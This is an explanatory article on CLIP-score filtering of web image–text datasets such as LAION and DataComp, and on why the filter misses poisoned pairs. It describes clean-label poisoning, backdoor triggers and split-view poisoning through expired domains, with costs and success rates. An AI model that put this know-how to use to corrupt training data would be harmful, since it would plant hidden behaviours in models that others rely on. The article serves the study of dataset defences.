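# CLIP-score checks for image–text consistency and why poisoned pairs pass them

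## What does a CLIP score measure?

Models that handle both images and text learn from very large collections of image–text pairs. Most of these pairs come from web pages, where a crawler saves each image with its alt-text, the short description that the page's author attached to it. Much of that text has little to do with the image. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes a pool of 12.8 billion pairs collected this way, and its examples of noise include a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". Nobody can check billions of pairs by hand, so dataset builders use a model called CLIP, which turns the image into one list of numbers and the text into another. The CLIP score is the similarity between the two lists, and the builders drop pairs that score below a threshold.

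A low CLIP score is also used as a warning sign of poisoning, where someone plants pairs in a model's training data to corrupt it. The check is useful for removing unrelated web text even if some junk gets through, but an attacker may know about the filter and pick pairs that score well.

### Two encoders and a matching task

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a piece of text into a vector. These vectors, called embeddings, have the same length (512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 version), which makes them directly comparable.

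CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, the team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first tried training a network to predict each caption's exact words, but this was inefficient, so they switched to the easier task of predicting only which text as a whole belongs to which image.

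The task works on batches. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so there were 32,768 correct combinations of image and text and more than a billion wrong ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the correct combinations and lower that of the wrong ones. Researchers call this contrastive training. For image i in the batch, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss(i) = −log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) )

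where xᵢ is the image's embedding, yᵢ is the embedding of its own text, the sum runs over every text in the batch, and τ is a "temperature" that the model learns along the way. A matching term compares each text with every image, and the total loss averages the two directions. The loss is small when an image's own text is clearly more similar to it than the other texts in the batch are. Nothing in it asks whether the text is true, complete or well written.

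### The cosine, and a second number with the same name

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

CLIP score = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

When both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the score is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For example, if an image embedding is (0.6, 0.8), a text embedding of (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A text embedding of (−0.6, 0.8) gives −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees. The second text looks like a poor match in this two-dimensional example, but 0.28 is a good score in CLIP's real embedding space.

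A related number causes a lot of confusion. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed using CLIP to grade machine-written captions. They had never seen a negative cosine, and the values they saw generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so they stretched the scale to make it easier to read:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.28 becomes a score of 0.70, and any cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1. Hessel and colleagues warn that this factor suits only ViT-B/32.

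Later papers use the names inconsistently. Gadre and colleagues use "CLIP score" for the raw cosine, while *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of poison filtering, uses both "CLIP score" and "CLIPScore" for its baseline filter. A reader who copies a threshold therefore has to check which scale it is on. In the DataComp pool, a threshold of 0.28 on the raw cosine removes about 70% of the pairs. On the rescaled metric, 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of 0.112 and would remove well under a tenth of them. From here on, "CLIP score" means the raw cosine.

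There is decent evidence that the number tracks something people care about. Hessel and colleagues took 250 personal photographs that had never been online, had two captioning systems describe each one, and asked three people which description was more accurate. CLIPScore picked the majority's choice 86% of the time, when the people themselves agreed 93% of the time. (Rescaling doesn't change the order of positive scores, so the result carries over to the raw cosine.)

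### Why a good match scores about 0.3

In practice, a good caption scores about 0.3, although the scale ends at 1. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, scored each of ten famous artworks against all ten titles. The Mona Lisa gets 0.32 with its own title and Guernica gets 0.29. Across all ten works, the correct titles score between 0.27 and 0.33 and the wrong ones between 0.03 and 0.20, so the two ranges don't overlap.

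This is because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 captioned photographs and measured a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the image embeddings and the centre of the text embeddings, on a sphere of radius 1. Embeddings within each region are also close together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts, so a photograph typically sits closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

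These figures give a rough estimate of where the useful part of the scale begins. The average cosine between an image and a randomly chosen caption equals the dot product of the two centres, which is about 0.15 if all three figures describe the same version of CLIP. Unrelated pairs would then cluster around 0.15 and good ones around 0.3, so a filter's threshold would have to fall between those values.

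The training loss helps explain why the scores stay so low. It depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch doesn't change it. CLIP's temperature ended up at 1/100, which multiplies every difference by 100 before the exponential. If an image's own text scores 0.30 and the other 32,767 texts in the batch all score 0.15, the correct text outweighs any single rival by a factor of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million. The model already gives it a probability of 99%, so raising its cosine to 0.9 would barely reduce the loss. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that finding the right caption for an image requires only that the true pair rank above the others, however far its similarity is from 1.

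That explains why nothing pushes the gap closed. Liang and colleagues found that the loss also pushes against closing it. The loss rose when they moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other at CLIP's own temperature, though this effect faded at higher temperatures. The gap also exists before training, because two randomly initialized encoders each output a narrow cone of vectors, and the cones point in different directions. To separate the two causes, the team trained one model normally and another whose cones they had first aligned. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the normal model and, despite the alignment, from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other.

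Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival accounts that attribute the gap to the loss itself, mismatched training pairs, insufficient training, or an imbalance of information between images and captions. There is no obvious fix either. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that a simple linear correction brings the two regions together, but accuracy over ten image-classification datasets eventually falls as the gap shrinks.

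A more pressing problem for filtering is that the scale of the scores differs between encoders. Gadre and colleagues scored their pool with two of OpenAI's CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, and recorded the cosine threshold that keeps each share of the pool.

| Share of pool kept | Threshold, ViT-B/32 | Threshold, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 |
| Top 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
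| Top 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| Top 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| Top 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| Top 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

On ViT-B/32, four fifths of the pairs in the pool score between 0.193 and 0.325. That range is narrow, so raising the threshold slightly, from 0.281 to 0.300, cuts the share of pairs kept from 30% to 20%. Using the same threshold with another encoder changes the share more. LAION chose a threshold of 0.28 for ViT-B/32 when it built LAION-2B. That threshold keeps about 30% of this pool on ViT-B/32 and between 10% and 20% on ViT-L/14.

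The two columns differ by 0.02 at the top of the table and 0.064 at the bottom, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. The difference also varies for the average scores of whole datasets. CC12M, a collection of web images with their alt-text, drops from 0.306 to 0.268 between the two encoders, while YFCC15M, a subset of a large public photo collection, drops from 0.262 to 0.198. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) offers one likely reason, which is that the size of the modality gap varies with the size of both encoders. A cosine threshold therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which encoder produced the scores. A threshold such as "keep the top 30%" at least fixes how much data is kept.

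### What a single number leaves out

The image encoder compresses a whole picture into one vector, the text encoder compresses the whole text into another, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is a single number. That number does not indicate whether a caption contains a wrong word, or which word it is. If the caption "a red bus outside a bakery" scores 0.27, the image might show both the bus and the bakery, or it might show the bus outside a bank.

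A wrong detail often lowers the CLIP score. Hessel and colleagues tested this on captions with a single noun phrase swapped, for instance "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption outscored the altered one 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But that test compares two versions of a caption, whereas a dataset filter has only one and must accept or reject it based on its absolute score. The captions in *FINEMATCH* (2024), a dataset for detecting mismatched details, contain deliberate errors and still average CLIP scores between 0.3 and 0.35. If ViT-B/32 produced those scores, the average erroneous caption would rank in the top fifth of the DataComp pool.

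CLIP scores also handle word order poorly. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that contrastive training can produce a strong image model from an unordered bag of words. The loss therefore does little to make the text encoder distinguish "a dog chasing a man" from "a man chasing a dog", and the two captions may get nearly the same score.

### Terms for poisoning and detection

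In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might plant a few hundred image–text pairs that teach a model to call cats aeroplanes. Li and colleagues distinguish targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger at test time, from a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the picture.

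A dirty-label poison is a pair whose text visibly fails to describe its image, such as a photograph of a cat with the caption "an aeroplane on a runway". A CLIP score can register this kind of mismatch. A clean-label poison is a pair that looks correctly matched to a human viewer. For example, an attacker might take an accurately captioned cat photograph and change its pixels, too slightly for anyone to notice, so that an encoder's output for the photograph resembles its output for an aeroplane. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes an attack of this type on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text in reply.

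The checking encoder is the model whose embeddings the filter compares. The trained model's encoder is the vision encoder inside the model that will learn from the data the filter keeps. The two may be the same network or quite different ones.

Many vision-language models go through visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on images paired with instructions, answers or whole dialogues. A typical example might pair a photograph of a kitchen with the question "What should I clean first?" and a paragraph of advice. Such texts can be much longer than CLIP's text encoder accepts.

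Judging a filter requires at least two rates. Poison recall is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and the clean false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 poisoned pairs and 99,000 clean ones. A filter that removes 900 poisoned pairs and 4,950 clean pairs has a poison recall of 90% and a clean false-positive rate of 5%. Even with these rates, only about 15% of the pairs it removes are poisoned, because clean pairs far outnumber poisoned ones in the dataset.

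Neither rate shows whether the attack still works. To find out, researchers train a model on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. If it calls 80 out of 100 test cats aeroplanes, the rate is 80%. High recall does not guarantee a low success rate. Li and colleagues report that their own filter removed 91% of the poisoned examples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack. In a follow-up test, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time on a model trained without the detected poisons, and the rate fell to 1.6% only when they removed every poisoned example.

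## How do LAION and DataComp select pairs by CLIP score?

LAION and DataComp established the usual approach to building open image–text datasets. Both select web pairs by their CLIP scores, using OpenAI's models. LAION is a non-profit research organisation that released its first large dataset in 2021. DataComp is a dataset-design competition that followed in 2023, with several LAION members on its team. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of DataComp, treats CLIP-score selection as the main filtering step in both pipelines. The remaining pairs are used to train new CLIP models and image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

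### One pair's route into LAION-400M

Suppose an online shop shows a photograph of a red teapot with the alt-text "red enamel teapot". Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public web pages, saves a copy of the page. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how LAION's volunteers turned such pages, crawled between 2014 and 2021, into training pairs.

LAION's scripts read Common Crawl's metadata files, which hold each page's links and image tags but not the rest of the page. A script finds the teapot's tag, copies the image's address and alt-text, and downloads the image. It drops the pair if the text has fewer than five characters, the image file is smaller than 5 KB, or the dataset already contains the same address with the same text.

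The script then computes the pair's CLIP score with ViT-B/32 and drops the pair if the score is below 0.3. If the teapot pair scores 0.33, it stays. As a safety check, LAION also compares the image embedding with the embeddings of category words to tag pornographic images and drop those that might be illegal.

The teapot's entry in the finished dataset is one row of metadata with the image's address, the text, the CLIP score, the image's dimensions and tags for licence and explicit content. The public release doesn't include the photograph, so anyone who wants to train on the 413 million pairs has to download the images again from their original addresses.

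Schuhmann writes that the team chose a cutoff of 0.3 after trying different values and having people judge how well the texts fit the images. Values of 0.28 and 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases", but the team chose 0.3 to be conservative. He doesn't say how many pairs people looked at or how often they disagreed. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), the short paper on the same dataset, mentions only "human inspections".

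The team annotated 3,456 pairs from the finished dataset and found three bad captions, or 0.09%. That is a good result for cleaning web text, but the sample included only pairs that passed the filter, so it doesn't show how many well-matched pairs the filter threw away.

### A lower threshold and a second encoder in LAION-5B

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) was 14 times larger than the previous release. It kept the same basic method and added a language detector, which sorts each alt-text into English, another language or no clear language. Texts with no clear language are often names of products and places. LAION scored the English pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and all the others with a multilingual version of CLIP.

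| Part of LAION-5B | Checking encoder | Threshold | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| Other languages | Multilingual CLIP | 0.26 | 2.26 billion |
| No clear language | Multilingual CLIP | 0.26 | 1.27 billion |

The 0.26 threshold isn't necessarily more lenient than the 0.28 one, because the two numbers come from different encoders.

Beaumont (2022) estimates in *LAION-5B*, the blog post announcing the release, that this step removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates. That is a larger share than in DataComp's pool, where a cut at 0.28 on ViT-B/32 removes about 70%. Either LAION's candidates were noisier or the estimate includes pairs lost at other steps.

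Neither the blog post nor the paper explains why LAION stopped using 0.3 as the threshold. Beaumont writes only that LAION chose both new thresholds by human inspection of test results. Schuhmann had already found the new English threshold acceptable in many cases, and it yields more data. LAION wanted a dataset of billions of pairs, so size is a plausible motive, but this is a guess.

LAION began collecting with ViT-B/32 because OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models, and the team kept using it for consistency. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that a model this small may leave in more weakly matched pairs and remove more good ones than a larger model would. They expected ViT-L/14 to produce a cleaner dataset but left the test for later. Compute time would have been a consideration too. Beaumont reports that one GPU processes 1,800 samples per second with ViT-B/32 and 312 with ViT-L/14.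 At those speeds, scoring 50 billion candidates takes about 320 GPU-days with the small model and about 1,850 with the large one.

### DataComp makes the filter an experiment

LAION's team picked a CLIP-score threshold by looking at pairs. DataComp's team tried many filters, trained a model on the pairs each one kept, and compared the models. *ANNOUNCING DATACOMP* (Ilharco, 2023) describes the goal as designing the dataset that gives the best CLIP model for a fixed amount of computing.

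DataComp gives participants a pool of pairs that has not been filtered by CLIP score. To build it, Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion pairs of image addresses and text from Common Crawl's 2014–2022 snapshots, tried to download 40 billion of them and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe content and near-copies of the test images, then drew the final 12.8 billion pairs at random. Each pair comes with precomputed CLIP scores, so participants can apply a threshold without running CLIP.

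Every participant uses the same training code. At the largest of four scales, it trains a ViT-L/14 CLIP model from scratch on 12.8 billion samples, repeating pairs if the filtered dataset is smaller. The model is then tested on 38 tasks without further training. These tasks use ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as well as satellite images and tissue scans, and some involve finding the right caption for a picture.

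The public code from DataComp includes several baseline filters that use the CLIP score:

- Keep the 30% of the pool with the highest ViT-L/14 scores.
- Keep every pair that scores above 0.25 on ViT-B/32.
- Copy the recipe for LAION-5B's English part, often called LAION-2B, by keeping English pairs that score above 0.28 on ViT-B/32.

Whether a pair stays depends only on its own score under a fixed threshold, but also on the rest of the pool under a "keep the top 30%" rule. If the pool contains more junk, the top-30% cutoff falls and weaker pairs get in.

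DataComp's best baseline adds an image-based filter to the first rule. This second filter drops non-English and very short captions, sorts the remaining images into 100,000 clusters by their ViT-L/14 embeddings, and keeps the clusters nearest to ImageNet's training images. It doesn't compare images with their text. The 1.4 billion pairs that pass both filters make up DataComp-1B, the dataset the team released for general use.

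Gadre and colleagues report these results at the largest scale:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| LAION-2B recipe | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 0.636 |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| Top 30% and image-based (DataComp-1B) | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.663 |

ImageNet scores somewhat overstate DataComp-1B's overall quality, because its image-based filter selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's. Adding that filter raises the ImageNet score by 2.8 points but the average score by only 1.3. On the caption-finding tasks, the old LAION recipe scored slightly higher than DataComp-1B (0.620 against 0.608).

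The improvement seems to come from the filters. At a smaller scale, DataComp applied LAION's filtering method to its own pool and compared the result with an equal number of pairs from LAION-2B. Models trained on the two sets reached 55.3% and 55.7% on ImageNet, respectively, so the new pool was no better than LAION's source.

Both halves of the DataComp-1B filter use image embeddings from the same ViT-L/14, so an image that produces a misleading embedding could affect both. Stricter filtering also means that training repeats each remaining pair more often. With 1.4 billion pairs and 12.8 billion training samples, training uses each pair about nine times, including any poisoned pair that passed the filter.

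### Accuracy was the only test

LAION checked its datasets by training models on them. For LAION-400M, the team trained a version of the image generator DALL-E on about 7.2 million images and found the generated images good enough for a proof of concept. They later trained CLIP models on the same dataset, and their ViT-B/32 reached 62.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's original. DataComp ranks filters directly by model accuracy.

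Neither project reports planting poisoned pairs and counting how many the filter removed. The DataComp paper mentions poisoning to explain why the release includes a hash for each image, as a safeguard against later tampering, but does not present the CLIP threshold as a defence.

Good accuracy can't replace that test, because an attacker may want the model to mislabel only one particular photograph or one kind of photograph. Such a model could still score 79% on ImageNet, because the benchmark averages over tens of thousands of other images.

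*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) gives one explanation of why CLIP filtering improves accuracy. Training adjusts the model on a fixed set of pairs until matching pairs have similar embeddings, while filtering uses a fixed model to select pairs whose embeddings are already similar. Both have the same objective, so the filter gives the new model examples that suit its training, and by this measure a poisoned pair with a high score is equally suitable.

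### The image can change after the score

A more basic problem, which no threshold can fix, is that LAION computed each score once, while the people who train on the dataset download the images months or years later. According to the *LAION-5B* datasheet, the filtering took place between September 2021 and January 2022. LAION did not save the raw images and does not guarantee that the linked ones will stay online.

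Suppose the teapot shop closes and its web domain expires. Whoever registers the domain next can put a different picture at the old address. The row in LAION-400M still has the text "red enamel teapot" and the score of 0.33, but that score was computed from the original photograph.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builder and its later users see different images. They found that 0.71% of LAION-400M's images, nearly three million, and 0.29% of LAION-2B's were on expired domains. They estimate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. Domains can expire even before a dataset is released. COYO-700M, another web dataset, took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day about 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

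Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's intended label in 60% of cases. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. LAION's rate of three bad captions in 3,456 implies about 360,000 bad captions in the whole dataset, roughly 360 times the number of images replaced in the attack. An error rate that hardly matters for ordinary noise can therefore still leave room for an attack of this size.

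The CLIP filter had already run, so none of those 1,000 replacements had to pass it. Scoring the images again after download, which Carlini and colleagues didn't test, would probably catch some of them, because a replacement chosen without regard to the filter may match its caption poorly.

Images in these datasets do change, so attackers have a real opportunity. The same team compared LAION-400M's original image embeddings with those of fresh downloads and counted 175 million changed images by April 2022 and 183 million by August, more than two fifths of the dataset. The count may include images that were only resized or recompressed, because it covers any image whose new embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.99 with the old one. The researchers looked through a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that appeared malicious.

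The proposed defence is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if even one byte of the file does. The dataset's builder publishes a hash for each image, and the download program discards any file that doesn't match. LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B now come with hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download program, has an option to check them. DataComp included hashes from the start.

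But a hash check also rejects images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues tried this on CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned web images from 2018. About 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Fingerprints that tolerate small edits would keep most of those, but an attacker can design an image to fool such fingerprints.

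A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If a poisoned pair was already online at the time of the crawl and scored above the CLIP threshold, its hash will match too.

### The filter in 2025 and 2026

The LAION and DataComp datasets are still in use. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that most community versions of CLIP rely on open web datasets, most commonly LAION's. *TuringViT* (2026), which introduces a new image encoder, draws images from both DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, although it generates new captions and ranks them by a relative score. CLIP-score thresholds from 2022 and 2023 therefore still partly determine which images are available to such a project.

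Newer web datasets filter pairs in the same way. *DanQing* (2026) started with about 1.05 billion Chinese pairs from Common Crawl's 2024–2025 data and kept 99.9 million after steps that included an image–text alignment filter, which it describes as following LAION-400M. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) dropped pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20 on a multilingual CLIP model when preparing data for its image generator.

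The filter is also standard in curation software. NVIDIA's *Interleaved Filters*, a documentation page for its NeMo Curator toolkit, gives a default threshold of 0.15. NVIDIA describes this value as balanced and says it drops mostly unrelated pairs. It lists 0.20 as stricter and 0.30 or more as very strict, suitable for caption datasets with manual review. LAION-400M's threshold would count as very strict, though LAION applied it to raw web text.

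These labels apply to NVIDIA's default model. On OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a threshold of 0.15 would keep more than 90% of DataComp's pool, and on ViT-L/14 it would keep between 50% and 90%. NVIDIA treats its defaults as starting points and advises users to plot their own scores and choose a threshold from the percentiles. It also recommends running the CLIP filter after the checks for blur and QR codes, as the last step, because it takes far more compute than they do.

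Some teams now use the score to filter synthetic data, where the text comes from a model or a prompt instead of alt-text. *BlendFusion* (2026) describes a pipeline that renders images, captions them with a vision-language model and optionally drops pairs with a low CLIPScore. *SD-MAR* (2026) uses a threshold of 15, apparently on a scale that multiplies the cosine by 100. This filter removed 6 of 2,074 pairs from one set and none from two others, which had 2,990 and 937 pairs. The average scores in the three sets were between 21 and 25, well above the threshold.

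## What mistakes does the score make on ordinary web pairs?

Even without an attacker, a CLIP-score filter keeps some bad pairs and drops some good ones. The bad pairs it keeps often have the caption printed in the image, a caption vague enough to suit any picture, or a caption that names the right objects but describes them wrongly. The good pairs it drops tend to have unusual subjects, or captions about things the picture doesn't show.

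### Captions printed in the image

CLIP recognizes text in images, so if the alt-text for a book cover repeats the title, the pair scores well even when the cover has no picture on it. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) judged by eye what connected each image to its caption in 500 pairs from LAION.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
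| The picture, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the printed text | 19.1% |
| The printed text only | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

Printed text matched the caption in about 40% of the pairs, and in a fifth of them it was the only link.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) got similar results at a much larger scale. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION-2B images and found text in 54.6% of them. In a third of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption.

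To measure how much the printed words add to the score, the team erased them, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and scored the images again with ViT-B/32. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing randomly placed areas lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. In DataComp's pool, 0.336 would rank in the top 10% and 0.297 just outside the top 20%. Since 0.297 is still above LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28, many of these pairs would have passed without their text. Some scored higher after the text was erased.

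Lin and colleagues found that images full of caption text dominate the 5% of LAION-2B with the highest scores, so a stricter threshold increases the proportion of these images in the filtered data. Maini and colleagues scored 64 million LAION pairs and kept the top half. A model trained on that half reached 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 26.3% of a model trained on all the pairs for the same number of steps. When they masked the printed text before scoring and again kept the top half, accuracy rose to 32.5%.

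Whether a text-only pair counts as bad depends on what the model is for. In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues added different types of pairs to a small training set and found that text-only pairs hurt image classification about as much as pairs with the wrong image. But Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Devil is in the Details* that a model that has to read signs or documents needs some of this data.

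Yu and colleagues, a ByteDance team that entered the DataComp competition, found a simple way to reduce the effect of printed text on the score, which is to flip each image left to right before scoring it. OpenAI trained CLIP without mirrored images, so it reads mirrored words poorly but still recognizes a mirrored dog. If a pair's score drops sharply after the flip, the original score was probably due to printed text.

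The bias can also carry over into new encoders. Lin and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with an open version trained on LAION-2B and found that the open version responded more strongly to printed text. Anyone who checks pairs with that version inherits an error that the first filter helped to create.

### Captions that suit any picture

Property websites often label their photographs "Listing Image 7" or something similar. Such a caption says nothing about the picture, but the word "image" raises its similarity to every picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, correct for this by checking how well the caption fits other images and how well the image fits other captions. For pair i in a random batch, they compute

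R = (τ/2) × [ log Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) + log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ / τ) ]

s-CLIPLoss = R − CLIP score

where x and y are image and text embeddings and τ is CLIP's temperature. The first sum compares the image with every caption in the batch, and the second compares the caption with every image. The result is CLIP's own training loss for the pair, multiplied by τ, so a lower value is better. Wang and colleagues average it over ten random batches.

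Suppose a generic caption scores 0.26 with its own image and 0.22 with every other image in the batch, while a specific caption scores 0.24 with its own image and 0.10 with every other image. Both images score 0.10 with all the other captions. The batch has 32,768 pairs and τ is 0.01.

| | Generic caption | Specific caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| Image against all captions | 0.260 | 0.240 |
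| Caption against all images | 0.324 | 0.240 |
| R, the average of the two rows above | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| s-CLIPLoss | 0.032 | 0.000 |

For the generic caption, the third row is 0.01 × log(e²⁶ + 32,767 × e²²), or 0.324. Each wrong image adds less to the sum than the right one, but together they add more. For the specific caption, the wrong images add almost nothing. On ViT-L/14, DataComp's top-30% cutoff is 0.243, so an ordinary filter would keep the generic pair and drop the specific one. s-CLIPLoss ranks the specific pair above the generic one.

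Real pairs change rank in the same way. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a photograph captioned "San Juan Islands Friday Harbor" has a lower CLIP score than 78% of the dataset but ranks in the top 24% on s-CLIPLoss. A pair captioned "Listing Image 7" drops from the top 36% to just below the middle. Replacing the CLIP score with s-CLIPLoss raised the average over DataComp's 38 tests by 0.4 to 3.0 points, depending on the encoder.

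The correction still uses the same embeddings as the original score, so it can't separate a true caption from a false one if CLIP gives them nearly the same embedding.

### Right objects, wrong description

The score often makes mistakes when two captions mention the same things. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tests this with 1,776 cases built from 80 generated scenes and edited copies of them. In one case, a red tin becomes blue and the rest of the scene stays the same. Each image has its own caption, and the captions differ only in the edited phrase. An encoder passes a case if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, or 16.7%.

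None of the 22 encoders tested beat that rate. The best, a large version of SigLIP-2 (a newer model of the same type as CLIP), reached 13.9%. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which LAION used as its filter, reached 4.4%.

The encoders probably do worse than chance because they embed the original and edited images almost identically, with an average cosine of 0.986 between them on CLIP. If "red tin" scores higher than "blue tin" with one image, it will usually do so with the other too, and the case fails. The edit changes the score less than the choice of words does, so the encoders can do worse than chance without any general tendency to score false captions higher.

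The encoders detect which colours are present but not which object has which colour. When the edit gave one object a new colour, pass rates ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders passed at most 5.8% of cases. *BindCLIP* (2026) attributes this to the wording, because swapping two attributes leaves the content words unchanged, and replacing a relation changes very few of them.

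Training the encoder differently can reduce these mistakes. DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed machine-written captions, was the exception on swapped colours, at 18.6%. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that retraining CLIP improved its result on a word-order test by 21.9%. But the filters behind LAION and DataComp used OpenAI's original CLIP models.

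Negation is even harder for CLIP. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave encoders an image and four descriptions to choose from. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what was in the picture, but only 3% when it stated what was missing. Most of the models they tested often chose a sentence that denied something plainly visible, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog.

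Newer encoders are no better. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on nine encoders in *Know-Thy-Not*. The largest SigLIP-2 model scored 23.9%, where guessing would give 25%. When they used that model to search for "a car is present but no traffic light", all five top results had a traffic light.

Kim and colleagues argue that the training method itself causes the errors on negated captions. In a simplified model, the score is a sum over concepts, with each concept's strength in the image multiplied by its weight in the text. For "a cat without a dog" to score lower on a picture with a dog, the text would need a negative weight on "dog". But the images that match this caption contain no dog, so the dog term is zero for all of them, and training to raise their scores doesn't push the weight below zero. At best, the weight is zero and the score ignores the dog. This argument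 covers only the part of the training loss that raises the scores of matching pairs. Kim and colleagues give a separate, rougher argument that training on wrong captions wouldn't solve the problem either.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that retrieval tests can't reliably show whether a model understands negation. They also found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, so the text embedding may contain the information. However, a filter that compares embeddings by plain cosine similarity benefits little from this information.

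Errors on negation probably do little damage on ordinary web text. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that only 0.7% of LAION-400M's captions contain a negation word. Wrong colours, places and relations are a more common risk in alt-text.

### Good pairs that score low

Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, in *Sieve*, collected examples of errors in both directions while developing a replacement filter.

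| Alt-text | What the image shows | CLIP score | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A view of the interior pool" | An indoor swimming pool | 0.23 | Good pair |
| "The Great Sphinx of Giza" | The Sphinx and the pyramids | 0.25 | Good pair |
| "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand" | A living room with a couch | 0.30 | Bad pair |
| A news sentence about a road closure | A construction site with water coming out | 0.31 | Bad pair |

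A threshold of 0.28 would keep both bad pairs and drop both good ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a good pair can score low because CLIP's training data contained few pairs like it, or because the data matched similar images with unrelated captions. The second explanation seems more likely for the Sphinx, since it is not a rare subject. CLIP may have learned from travel pages to associate such photographs with hotel lists and tour offers. This would also explain the living room's score, since pictures of hotel rooms often appear next to lists of places to stay.

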